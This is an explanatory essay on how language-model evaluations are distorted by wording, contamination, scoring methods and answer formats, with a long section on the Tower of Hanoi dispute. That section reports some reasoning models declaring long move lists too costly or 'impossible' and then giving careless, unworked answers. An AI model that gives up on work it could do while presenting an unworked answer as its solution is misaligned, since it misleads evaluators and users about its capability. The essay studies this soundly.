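The same statistics can compare chatbots with people. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-item section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. They ran each of six chatbots 20 times on both tests. For each item, they used logistic regression to predict success from the test-taker's score on the other items, then checked whether knowing whether the test-taker was a chatbot improved the prediction.

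The regression flagged ten items on each test. On the chemistry test, four of these favoured chatbots and six favoured students of equal overall ability. On the entrance exam, six favoured chatbots and four favoured people. As a control, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people 50 times. The regression then wrongly flagged no exam items, but it repeatedly flagged three chemistry items, one of them among the original ten. All three correlated poorly with the rest of the test, and the researchers recommend leaving out such items.

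Two chemistry experts then read the flagged chemistry items and attributed the chatbots' disadvantage to diagrams, long calculations and subtle wording. One question stated that "the volumes were measured under the same conditions", and test-takers had to see that, by Avogadro's law, they could therefore treat the ratio of gas volumes as a ratio of amounts of gas. The students got this right 78% of the time and the chatbots just over a third of the time. Spelling out the implication for the chatbots would probably contaminate the item, because drawing it takes knowledge of chemistry.

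The experts' explanations are weaker evidence than the statistics, because the experts knew beforehand which group each item favoured and didn't read the unflagged items, which may have had subtle wording too. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also much more alike than twenty students, so the effective sample of chatbot runs is smaller than 120.

A flag doesn't prove that an item is faulty, either. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF between groups of pupils from the text of 42,180 school test items. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test makers had included on purpose. A group can be good at mathematics overall but weak at one part of it. Likewise, if a new wording helps one model more than another, it may have removed an obstacle peculiar to that model or supplied a target skill that the model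 lacks. Statistics can identify the item, but someone has to read it to judge which explanation is more likely.

### The Key Problem

Reading every pair of wordings is slow, so evaluators would like a program to compare them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that people can express one idea in many different sentences, and that the best automatic tools for recognising when two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. They call this the Key Problem. They raise it mainly about scoring, where a program has to decide whether a model's reply matches the stored answer, but it applies equally to comparing two versions of a question.

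They describe three ways of coping. Testers can restrict the possible answers so that a program can check them, as in a multiple-choice test. They can use automatic graders, from older programs that count shared words to language models acting as judges. Or they can pay people to grade the answers. Restricting the answers makes scoring easier but doesn't help decide whether two questions are the same, so the remaining options for that are models and people.

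A model that associates "comoving" with Einstein might judge that the wordings "comoving" and "attached" differ, while a model that doesn't might judge them equivalent. Each judgment would depend on how the model reads the word, which also determines how it does on the item. The problem is less severe for small or old models, because a stronger model can reasonably judge wordings meant for them. For the strongest models there is no better judge, and a rival model may have learned the same associations from much the same text.

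Human checkers avoid this circularity because their reading doesn't depend on the model's. They can also decide whether a new sentence supplies a target skill, if they know what the test is meant to measure. Biderman and colleagues warn that human judgments are expensive and can be biased, especially when they are complex, and that training experts improves the judgments but doesn't scale. Behr's inconsistent reviewers are a reason to have at least two people read each pair independently. People also can't easily predict how difficult a wording will be for a model. A physicist would have had no reason to expect "comoving" to make GPT-5.2 fail but have no effect on either Gemini model. To find such differences, the evaluator has to run both wordings on several models.

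The amount of human checking needed depends on the kind of change. If a tester adds "Reply with the number only, in digits" to the template, two people can judge that one sentence for the whole benchmark, though they should also look for items where the answer isn't a number. They would have to compare a thousand pairs of wordings if the tester rewrote a thousand questions individually.

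## How far scores move when the meaning stays the same

Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and saw accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions could change which model scored higher, and they called for evaluators to use many prompts rather than one.

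*DOVE*, a later study by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, covered far more prompts. It combined 13 phrasings of the instructions with different answer labels, separators, option orders and numbers of worked examples, giving over 6,500 prompts for each of 7,800 multiple-choice questions. One model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99%. This range is a poor measure of the effect of wording, because one of the option orders put the correct answer first. A model that always picks the first option would get nearly every question right under that order. Changing only the phrasing of the instructions moved the accuracy of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, by 8 points.

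Both figures measure prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's results change across wording variants. This depends heavily on what the tester changes.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and typing errors

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; SQuAD, in which the model finds an answer in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of open questions about medical cases. To study vocabulary and sentence structure separately, the researchers used a language model to make two reworded versions of each test. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentences, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

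| Test | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the stored answer) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface word patterns than on grammar. But on MMLU the synonym version also reworded the answer options, which may have made the items harder. In their example, a question about Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong one, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". A student who had learned the standard term might hesitate. Knowing what a theory is called is arguably part of what a psychology exam measures, so this rewording may have changed the demand on a target skill.

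The losses of individual models also suggest that the altered items were harder. The eight models that scored 80% or more on the original MMLU came from five developers, yet all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Quirks of particular models would probably have produced more varied losses, though models trained on much the same text may share some quirks.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks but kept the answer options unchanged. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions, then tested 34 models on them. Most models still lost accuracy. On MMLU, 28 did worse on the paraphrases, five did about as well and one did better.

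*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes, including typing errors, stray characters around the prompt ("padding"), added context and paraphrases. The table shows how many points four of the eight models lost on the worst variant of each kind of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typing errors and other word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
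|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores by 1.2 points or less for all of the eight models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may really be robust to paraphrase, or that paraphrases written by a language model may be easier than the original questions because they use more standard language. An evaluator who carefully rewords a question should therefore expect a much smaller average effect than the headline figures for prompt sensitivity, although some of those figures may also reflect how programs score replies.

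### Why researchers disagree about rankings

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether rewording changes how models rank. Lunardi and colleagues call rankings relatively stable, but Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards brittle, and Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the order of six models in 63% of cases.

Part of the disagreement comes from how they count. The first two groups used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of models:

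> τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Lunardi and colleagues found τ values above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. With 34 models there are 561 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 still means that about 28 pairs changed order. Kostić and colleagues found similar values, from 0.87 to 0.99. With six models there are only 15 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, τ is still 0.87, but Romanou and colleagues count the ranking as changed.

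The stability of a ranking also depends on which models are compared. In Lunardi and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, so losing a few points can't put a model from the top below one from the bottom. The models of Kostić and colleagues were similarly spread out on MMLU, from 13% to 86%, but 20 of the 23 scored between 83% and 95% on SQuAD. MMLU therefore had the most stable ranking, even though it had the largest losses from synonyms. A change that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their order, while a much smaller change can reverse two models with close scores if it affects only one of them.

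Romanou and colleagues also made changes well beyond rewording. Rankings changed most when they put quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and much less when they split words or added spaces around punctuation. Someone choosing between two models a point or two apart shouldn't rely on a ranking from one wording, but paraphrasing is unlikely to make a weak model score higher than a strong one.

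### One item in five wordings

Average accuracy can stay the same while results on many individual items change. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models validated paraphrases of questions from four tests that require free-form answers: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Average accuracy across the wordings was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original. But on TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen3 1.7B solved 65 of 385 questions in their original wording. When each question was scored by the majority result across all wordings, the model lost 22 of those and gained 22 others, so its total was still 65.

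The paper reports a "mismatch rate" of 23% for this model, or about 89 questions. The model gained or lost a correct answer on only 44 of these. On the rest, it switched between answering incorrectly and not attempting the question.

Faghih and colleagues propose three measures of accuracy across wordings. Suppose a tester has four items, each with five wordings including the original. A model solves two of the items in all five wordings, one item in three wordings, and one in none.

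| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | Items solved in every wording | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Expected accuracy | Each item's share of solved wordings, averaged over items | (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0) / 4, or 65% |
| Any-wording accuracy | Items solved in at least one wording | 3 of 4, or 75% |

An ordinary benchmark uses one wording per item. This model would score 75% if the tester happened to pick one of the three wordings of the unstable item that the model answers correctly, and 50% otherwise.

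The gaps can be just as large for real models. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wordings. Its strict accuracy was 58.5%, its expected accuracy 73.7% and its any-wording accuracy 85.7%. On SimpleQA, its strict, expected and any-wording accuracies were 25.0%, 37.4% and 49.2%. The paper's tables list two different strict accuracies for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%, so the size of the gap there is uncertain.

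Expected accuracy is the natural choice for predicting how often users who word questions in their own ways will get a correct answer. Strict accuracy suits applications where even an occasional failure is a serious problem. Any-wording accuracy comes closer to measuring what a model can do at its best, which is why Faghih and colleagues treat it as a sign of "latent" knowledge.

Each extra wording a tester tries can only lower strict accuracy and raise any-wording accuracy. If a model had an independent 60% chance on each of five wordings, it would pass the strict test 8% of the time and the any-wording test 99% of the time. A model that guessed at random on all five wordings of a four-option multiple-choice item would pass the any-wording test 76% of the time. Faghih and colleagues largely avoid the guessing problem by requiring free-form answers, but results still aren't comparable unless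 the number of wordings is the same.

Any-wording accuracy may also overstate what models know, because some of the added correct answers may be guesses. When Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, six gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it attempted far more questions.

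Scores move less when models reason at length before answering. With reasoning switched on, the gap between strict and any-wording accuracy for Qwen3 32B on TruthfulQA shrank from 31 points to 18. Romanou and colleagues found a smaller benefit for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average loss from typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces fell from 2.8 points to 2.4 when it wrote out its reasoning.

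### Dividing the variance

Romanou and colleagues summarise the same kind of data in another way. They ask how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from some items being harder than others, and how much from the same item changing between right and wrong. If pᵢ is the share of variants in which the model solves item i, then:

> total variance = variance of pᵢ across items + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

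The first term on the right is item difficulty and the second is prompt sensitivity. In the four-item example, the values of pᵢ are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0. Only the unstable item contributes to prompt sensitivity, which is 0.6 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.06. The total variance is 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.228. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for 26% of the variance, and item difficulty for the other 74%.

Romanou and colleagues call this percentage the brittleness score. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models they tested and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures include the effects of typing errors and stray quotation marks, so they don't mean that half of the variance comes from paraphrasing.

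The prompt sensitivity score can also be high for a model that rarely fails. If a model solves every item in 95% of its variants, the items don't differ in difficulty, so prompt sensitivity accounts for all of the variance, even though the variance is very small. This may help explain why prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, where Romanou and colleagues suspect that many models already know most of the material. A reader needs the total variance as well as the percentage.

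Models can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their estimate of prompt sensitivity includes any such randomness, and they describe it as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between prompts explained 4% of the variance in fluency, one of its two measures of creative output, while repeated runs of the same prompt explained 34%. A tester who ran each prompt once could easily mistake that randomness for an effect of wording.

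*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) includes a separate term for variation between repeated runs. It also requires all wording variants to measure the same construct, so the tester keeps the task, benchmark content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method the same. Otherwise, part of the variance attributed to wording may come from giving the model different tests.

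### What a drop after rewording shows

A model may score lower on a reworded test because it had memorised the original questions (training-data contamination). The paraphrases may also be harder than the originals, or wrong. Or the model may have the skill but use it more successfully when the wording is familiar.

Researchers sometimes conclude from a drop in scores that a model had memorised the original questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions on the assumption that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop. That holds only if the new versions are exactly as hard. Some of them referred to things indirectly, so the model also had to work out what the question was about.

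Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, is more cautious about the cause. He tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 599 school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each model answered questions paraphrased by the other, with the answer options left unchanged.

| Model answering | ARC-Easy, original → paraphrase | ARC-Challenge, original → paraphrase |
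|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90% → 84% | 89% → 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 84% → 74% | 75% → 69% |

The drops are consistent, but the study does not rule out any of the three explanations. Navarro Carranza did not check whether the models had seen ARC in training. His automatic checks screened only for paraphrases that were empty, identical to the original or much shorter, and when he checked by hand, he found some that had added or lost information. Mistral's larger loss on the easy questions could also be due to Qwen's paraphrases, since the two models did not answer the same paraphrases.

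Two further comparisons would help separate the explanations. The tester can write new items, which no model can have memorised, and reword those. The tester can also give both wordings to people.

| Explanation | Rewording new items | Giving both wordings to people |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the original | No drop | No drop |
| The paraphrase is harder or wrong | Drop | Drop |
| The model relies on surface form | Drop | No drop |

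Faghih and colleagues had annotators judge whether about 1,250 pairs of questions asked the same thing. This checks whether the questions in each pair match in meaning, but not whether they are equally difficult. Checking difficulty would require having people answer the questions.

Evidence from new items is limited. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models handle long-term memories, reworded 50 of its items as a check. In one part of the test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, a difference of four items. Such small changes on a new test would fit the memorisation explanation, but the evidence is weak because the test measures how models behave rather than what they know, and 50 items are too few to detect a drop of a few points.

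Comparing old benchmarks with newer ones is an easier substitute, since models have had more opportunity to memorise the old ones. Lunardi and colleagues found that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and not statistically significant. All six benchmarks dated from 2017 to 2020, so even the newest was several years older than most of the models.

*SPENCE* (2026) uses four tests, released between 2018 and 2023, in which models turn English questions into database queries. It ranks paraphrases of the questions by how much their sentence structure differs from the original. Accuracy fell as the difference grew. Paraphrases that differ more are probably harder on any benchmark, so the fall alone doesn't show memorisation, but a steeper fall on the older tests would be evidence for it.

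A tester can find out whether faulty paraphrases are responsible by checking them more strictly and seeing whether the effect shrinks. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on GSM8K, and each model's average accuracy across wordings was 3 to 6 points below its accuracy on the original. Their annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If most of those pairs were bad paraphrases that the checks had let through, they could account for the whole drop.

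Faghih and colleagues then also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 98%. The share of questions on which the majority result differed from the original fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. For GPT-3.5 it stayed at about 12.7%. Bad paraphrases seem to have caused a good part of the stronger models' apparent instability and very little of GPT-3.5's.

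When TruthfulQA questions were reworded, GPT-4.1 failed 18 of the 309 it had originally solved and solved 13 of the 96 it had originally failed. Memorising the original wording can't explain the 13 gains, so Faghih and colleagues reasonably conclude that some apparent signs of training-data contamination are really sensitivity to wording. Memorisation could still have caused some of the 18 losses.

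### Rewriting a benchmark to defeat memorisation

Good new test questions are expensive. GPQA, a science benchmark of 448 questions written by experts, cost over $120,000, according to *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Evaluators would therefore like to keep using old benchmarks by rewriting the questions so that memorised answers no longer help.

Sun and colleagues tested this by creating the contamination themselves. They chose ten models that had passed three checks for having seen any of five benchmarks, then trained the models on the test questions. This gave them each model in a clean and a contaminated version, which evaluators of commercial models never have. They then tried 20 ways of rewriting the questions and judged each by two measures:

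> fidelity = share of items on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting
>
> resistance = share of rewritten items on which the clean and the contaminated model get the same result

Both measures compare individual items, because a model's average score can stay the same when the items it solves change. For example, a model might solve items 1 and 2 of a five-item test before the rewording and items 4 and 5 after it, scoring 40% both times.

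These are some of the results for MMLU, with the milder of two levels of contamination:

| Rewriting | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New question analysing the same concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Light rewriting mostly preserved the items but removed almost none of the unfair advantage. Heavier rewriting reduced the advantage but also changed the test. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve meaning was significantly more resistant to the advantage than no rewriting on all five benchmarks.

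The heavy rewriting turned some items into clearly different questions. "At what age can you vote?" became a question about voting in the United States, which made the stored answer wrong. A question asking for the products of an acid-base reaction became a request to compare that reaction with others of the same type.

The one striking success was translating RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional entities, into Chinese, which raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 with a fidelity of 0.962. But fidelity may have been high only because clean models could answer few of these questions in any language. On MMLU, the same translation did not improve resistance and lowered fidelity to 0.761.

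Fidelity is an imperfect measure of whether an item has changed, because models often change their answers even when the meaning stays the same. A perfect paraphrase would usually score below 1, so the 0.935 for synonyms could reflect altered items, models that are sensitive to wording, or both. Sun and colleagues recommend that people check the rewritten questions when fidelity is low.

Rewording probably fails as a remedy because a model can learn more from a test question than its exact words. If it was trained on the bakers' problem with the answer 364, it may well recall 364 whenever a question mentions two bakers, 30 loaves and a fortnight. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded duplicates of test items. Scores rose even on other items from the same benchmark, by about as much as with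 exact duplicates or more. Standard filters miss reworded duplicates because the text doesn't match. So a model that scores just as well after rewording may still have had the test in its training data.

A tester can go further and change the numbers. If the bakers make 50 loaves a day instead of 30, the right answer is 644, and a model that has only memorised 364 will get it wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with templates based on primary-school mathematics problems, and Kostić and colleagues report that changing the numbers affected scores especially strongly. But this creates a new item with harder or easier arithmetic, so the tester has to re-estimate its difficulty before comparing new scores with old ones.

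## The answer format as part of the test

Some of the swings in accuracy that researchers attribute to wording come from the scorer. A new prompt can change the form of a model's reply without changing the answer in it. If the scorer recognises only one form, the model appears to have lost an ability it still has.

### One reply, four scorers

Suppose a tester turns the bakers' problem into a multiple-choice item, with the options A) 182, B) 364, C) 420 and D) 784, and asks for the letter only. A model is inclined to reply:

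> Together they sell 26 loaves a day, so in a fortnight they sell three hundred and sixty-four.

The answer is right, but it contains neither the letter nor the number in digits. Whether it gets the mark depends on which of four common scoring methods the tester uses.

One method compares the probabilities of the option letters. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. The scorer looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token after the question and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer, without having the model write a reply. Since this model was about to write "Together", it might give that word 97%, "A" 0.5% and "B" 0.3%. The scorer would then record A, which is wrong. With a slightly different prompt, "B" might be more probable than "A", even though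 the model would have written the same sentence.

String matching compares the whole reply with the stored answer, "B", and gives 0. A looser version gives partial credit for shared words, but it would still give this reply nothing. It can also mark down a correct answer. In an example from Hua, Tang and colleagues' *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), "Fifty years" gets half marks against a stored answer of "50 years".

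A third kind of scorer extracts a final answer, for instance by taking the last number written in digits, and compares it with 364. Here it extracts 26 and gives a score of 0. Anyone who reads only the results file will think the model forgot to multiply by 14.

The last method gives a second language model the question, the stored answer and the reply, and has it judge whether the two answers match. The second model would almost certainly accept this reply.

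### How much sensitivity remains

Hua and colleagues asked how much prompt sensitivity would remain if a judge replaced the rigid scorers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format. One asked the model to write "I have chosen option" and then its choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may be poor evidence of its answer.

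The biggest change was on the ARC-Challenge science questions. When the researchers compared option probabilities, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% (what guessing would give) to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged written replies instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is arithmetically impossible with a standard deviation that small. A range of 1.7 points would fit.

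Rankings also varied less between templates. The table shows the average correlation between different templates' rankings of the four open-source models that the researchers scored both ways. A value of 1 means that every template put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

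The paper's main figures for the judge are higher (0.90 to 0.95) because they include three commercial models, which were presumably easy to tell apart from the small ones. Among the four small models, the ranking on GPQA Diamond still depended a good deal on the template.

A judge isn't always necessary, because rule-based scoring is a problem mainly when the rules are crude. On MATH, the researchers' rule-based scorer simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

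These results weaken much of the evidence that models are brittle. They also hold for two older models, so they can't be explained just by newer models being more robust. For Llama 2, the standard deviation across reworded prompts fell from 14 points to 2 when a judge did the scoring. But in the multiple-choice comparison, the models could write out a reply only when the judge scored them, and some of the improvement may come from that.

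Many individual items also remained unstable. Three students marked one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates hardly matter. The other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, and on GPQA Diamond nearly half the questions did.

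### What a judge gets wrong or overlooks

Judges also make mistakes. Hua and colleagues compared the judge's marks with the students' majority verdict, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 overall but 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks open questions about stories. The students agreed with one another about as poorly on NarrativeQA (0.69), so the low kappa may not be due to errors by the judge. Some of the questions probably have no clear line between right and wrong answers.

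A judge can even create prompt sensitivity. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it marked its own replies and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. If both judges marked the same replies, most of the variation in the first case came from Gemini's marking.

The example prompt in the paper tells the judge to ignore any explanation and consider only the final answer. But several of the NarrativeQA templates told the models to reply with a phrase and no explanation. A model could disobey that instruction by writing three paragraphs and still be marked correct. The students also judged only whether the answer was correct, so their marks don't show whether the models followed the instruction. The study therefore shows that correctness is fairly stable on average, but not that models reliably produce the form a prompt asks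 for. A correct answer in three paragraphs would still fail if a company's software accepted only a single letter.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The answer to the bakers' problem is easy to separate from its format. A 2025 dispute concerned a test in which most of the work was writing out the answer.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

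The models had to give the complete list of moves, each with the disk's number, its starting peg and its destination. Code extracted the list and a simulator ran it, and a reply with even one illegal move was marked wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to about zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

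All-or-nothing scoring makes a steep fall in scores likely in any case. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the 255 moves for eight disks 77% of the time and the 1,023 moves for ten disks 36% of the time. It will practically never complete the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. But random slips don't explain all the data. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed sooner with 12 disks than with ten.

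The best-known reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. He argued that the models were hitting their output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 82,000. Apple's revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where listing the moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this in his revised version and suggests that models choose to stop early.

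Some models evidently avoid working through long lists of moves. Lawrence Chan, in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and found that from nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and then produce an incorrect list without working through it. Sean Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk version, and the model concluded early in its reasoning that generating all the moves by hand was "impossible". Apple kept only replies in the requested format, but a careless list in that format would pass the filter and count as a failure to reason.

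There is better evidence of real difficulty at eight disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro make a fixed number of moves per request, starting each time from the position it had reached. This kept every reply short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. They ran only ten trials for each size, on one model.

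### Whether a program is a fair substitute

Lawsen also tried a different answer format. He asked four models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reported "very high accuracy", but ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Such a function is a few lines long regardless of the number of disks.

The Decoder, a news site, later reported that Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and that it was full of errors. Gary Marcus used this to dismiss the comment in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Marcus is a longtime critic of claims about language models and thinks Apple's paper is basically correct. But the case for accepting a program as an answer doesn't depend on Lawsen, because Chan made it seriously and separately.

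Chan argues that a model that can write the program, explain the method and suggest a shorter route understands the problem. He himself almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error, and would write a script too. He grants that there may be a limit on how many steps a model can carry out by hand, but considers that claim very different from saying it can't reason in general.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to examine the reasoning, not just obtain the solution. They compare the puzzle to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it instantly. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. This is a strong objection to the Lua test in particular, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise and a model may be able to recite the function from memory.

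To list the moves, a model needs a method and must track the disks through hundreds of steps, whereas to write the program it needs only the method or a memory of the code. If the construct is carrying out a long procedure, accepting a program removes the target skill and contaminates the test. If the construct is knowing how to solve the puzzle, the long list places a heavy demand on an access skill, and accepting a program is closer to a clarification, apart from the risk that the model recites memorized code.

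Apple's own results support this division. When the researchers put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt, accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if the models already knew the method and were failing to execute it. In response to the suggestion that this was peculiar to a famous puzzle, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the algorithm they supplied tries the possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, which leaves nearly all the searching to the model.

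A tester can measure execution more directly. A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, shuffles the disks' labels, forbids code and asks for only the first 30 moves. The tester can change the number of moves requested without changing the puzzle, and the shuffled labels prevent a model from copying out a memorised solution that uses the usual ones.

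### Puzzles with no solution

The other criticism of Apple's paper was that some of its items had no solution. In its river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs but not for six or more. The original experiment included puzzles with six or more pairs, so a model that correctly called them impossible would have scored 0. The tester has to remove these items or make "no solution" the right answer, because changing the answer format can't fix them.

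Shojaee and colleagues restricted the revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. They maintain that their main finding still holds, because most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs. The large puzzles were easy, though, because the boat held four people. One actor and agent can stay aboard and ferry the other pairs over one at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. The model did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which have few valid solutions. So some of the collapse came from impossible items, but the model still had difficulty with some solvable ones.

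### What later models do

The models in Apple's paper date from early 2025, and some later ones can carry out far longer procedures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could execute in one reply. The results were 2,176 steps for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded on the Tower of Hanoi at a difficulty level where every other model tested collapsed.

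Splitting up the work helps even more. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by dividing it among many separate model calls. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models a direct strategy for Checker Jumping and no outside tools. Their method has a model look several moves ahead when its first attempts at a step disagree. GPT-5.2 then solved puzzles with 17 counters a side, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models Apple tested had been failing at four a side, or 24 moves. But the newer scores are for a model combined with a procedure that divides and checks its work, so they don't show what the model would do in a single reply.

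The gap between working by hand and using a program has not closed. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on a different reasoning task with an adjustable number of steps. At a depth of 127, each model answered 3 of 100 items correctly without tools. With tools, Sol got all 50 right and Opus got 49 of 50. Reporting only one of the two scores would give a badly misleading picture of either model.

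### When format following counts

Format errors should count against a model in a test of usable output, but they are noise in a test of knowledge. A tester who wants to know whether a model can solve the bakers' problem should accept "three hundred and sixty-four", using a judge or a better extraction rule. A company whose software reads only digits should count the same reply as a failure if the prompt asked for digits, and otherwise treat it as evidence of a problem with the prompt.

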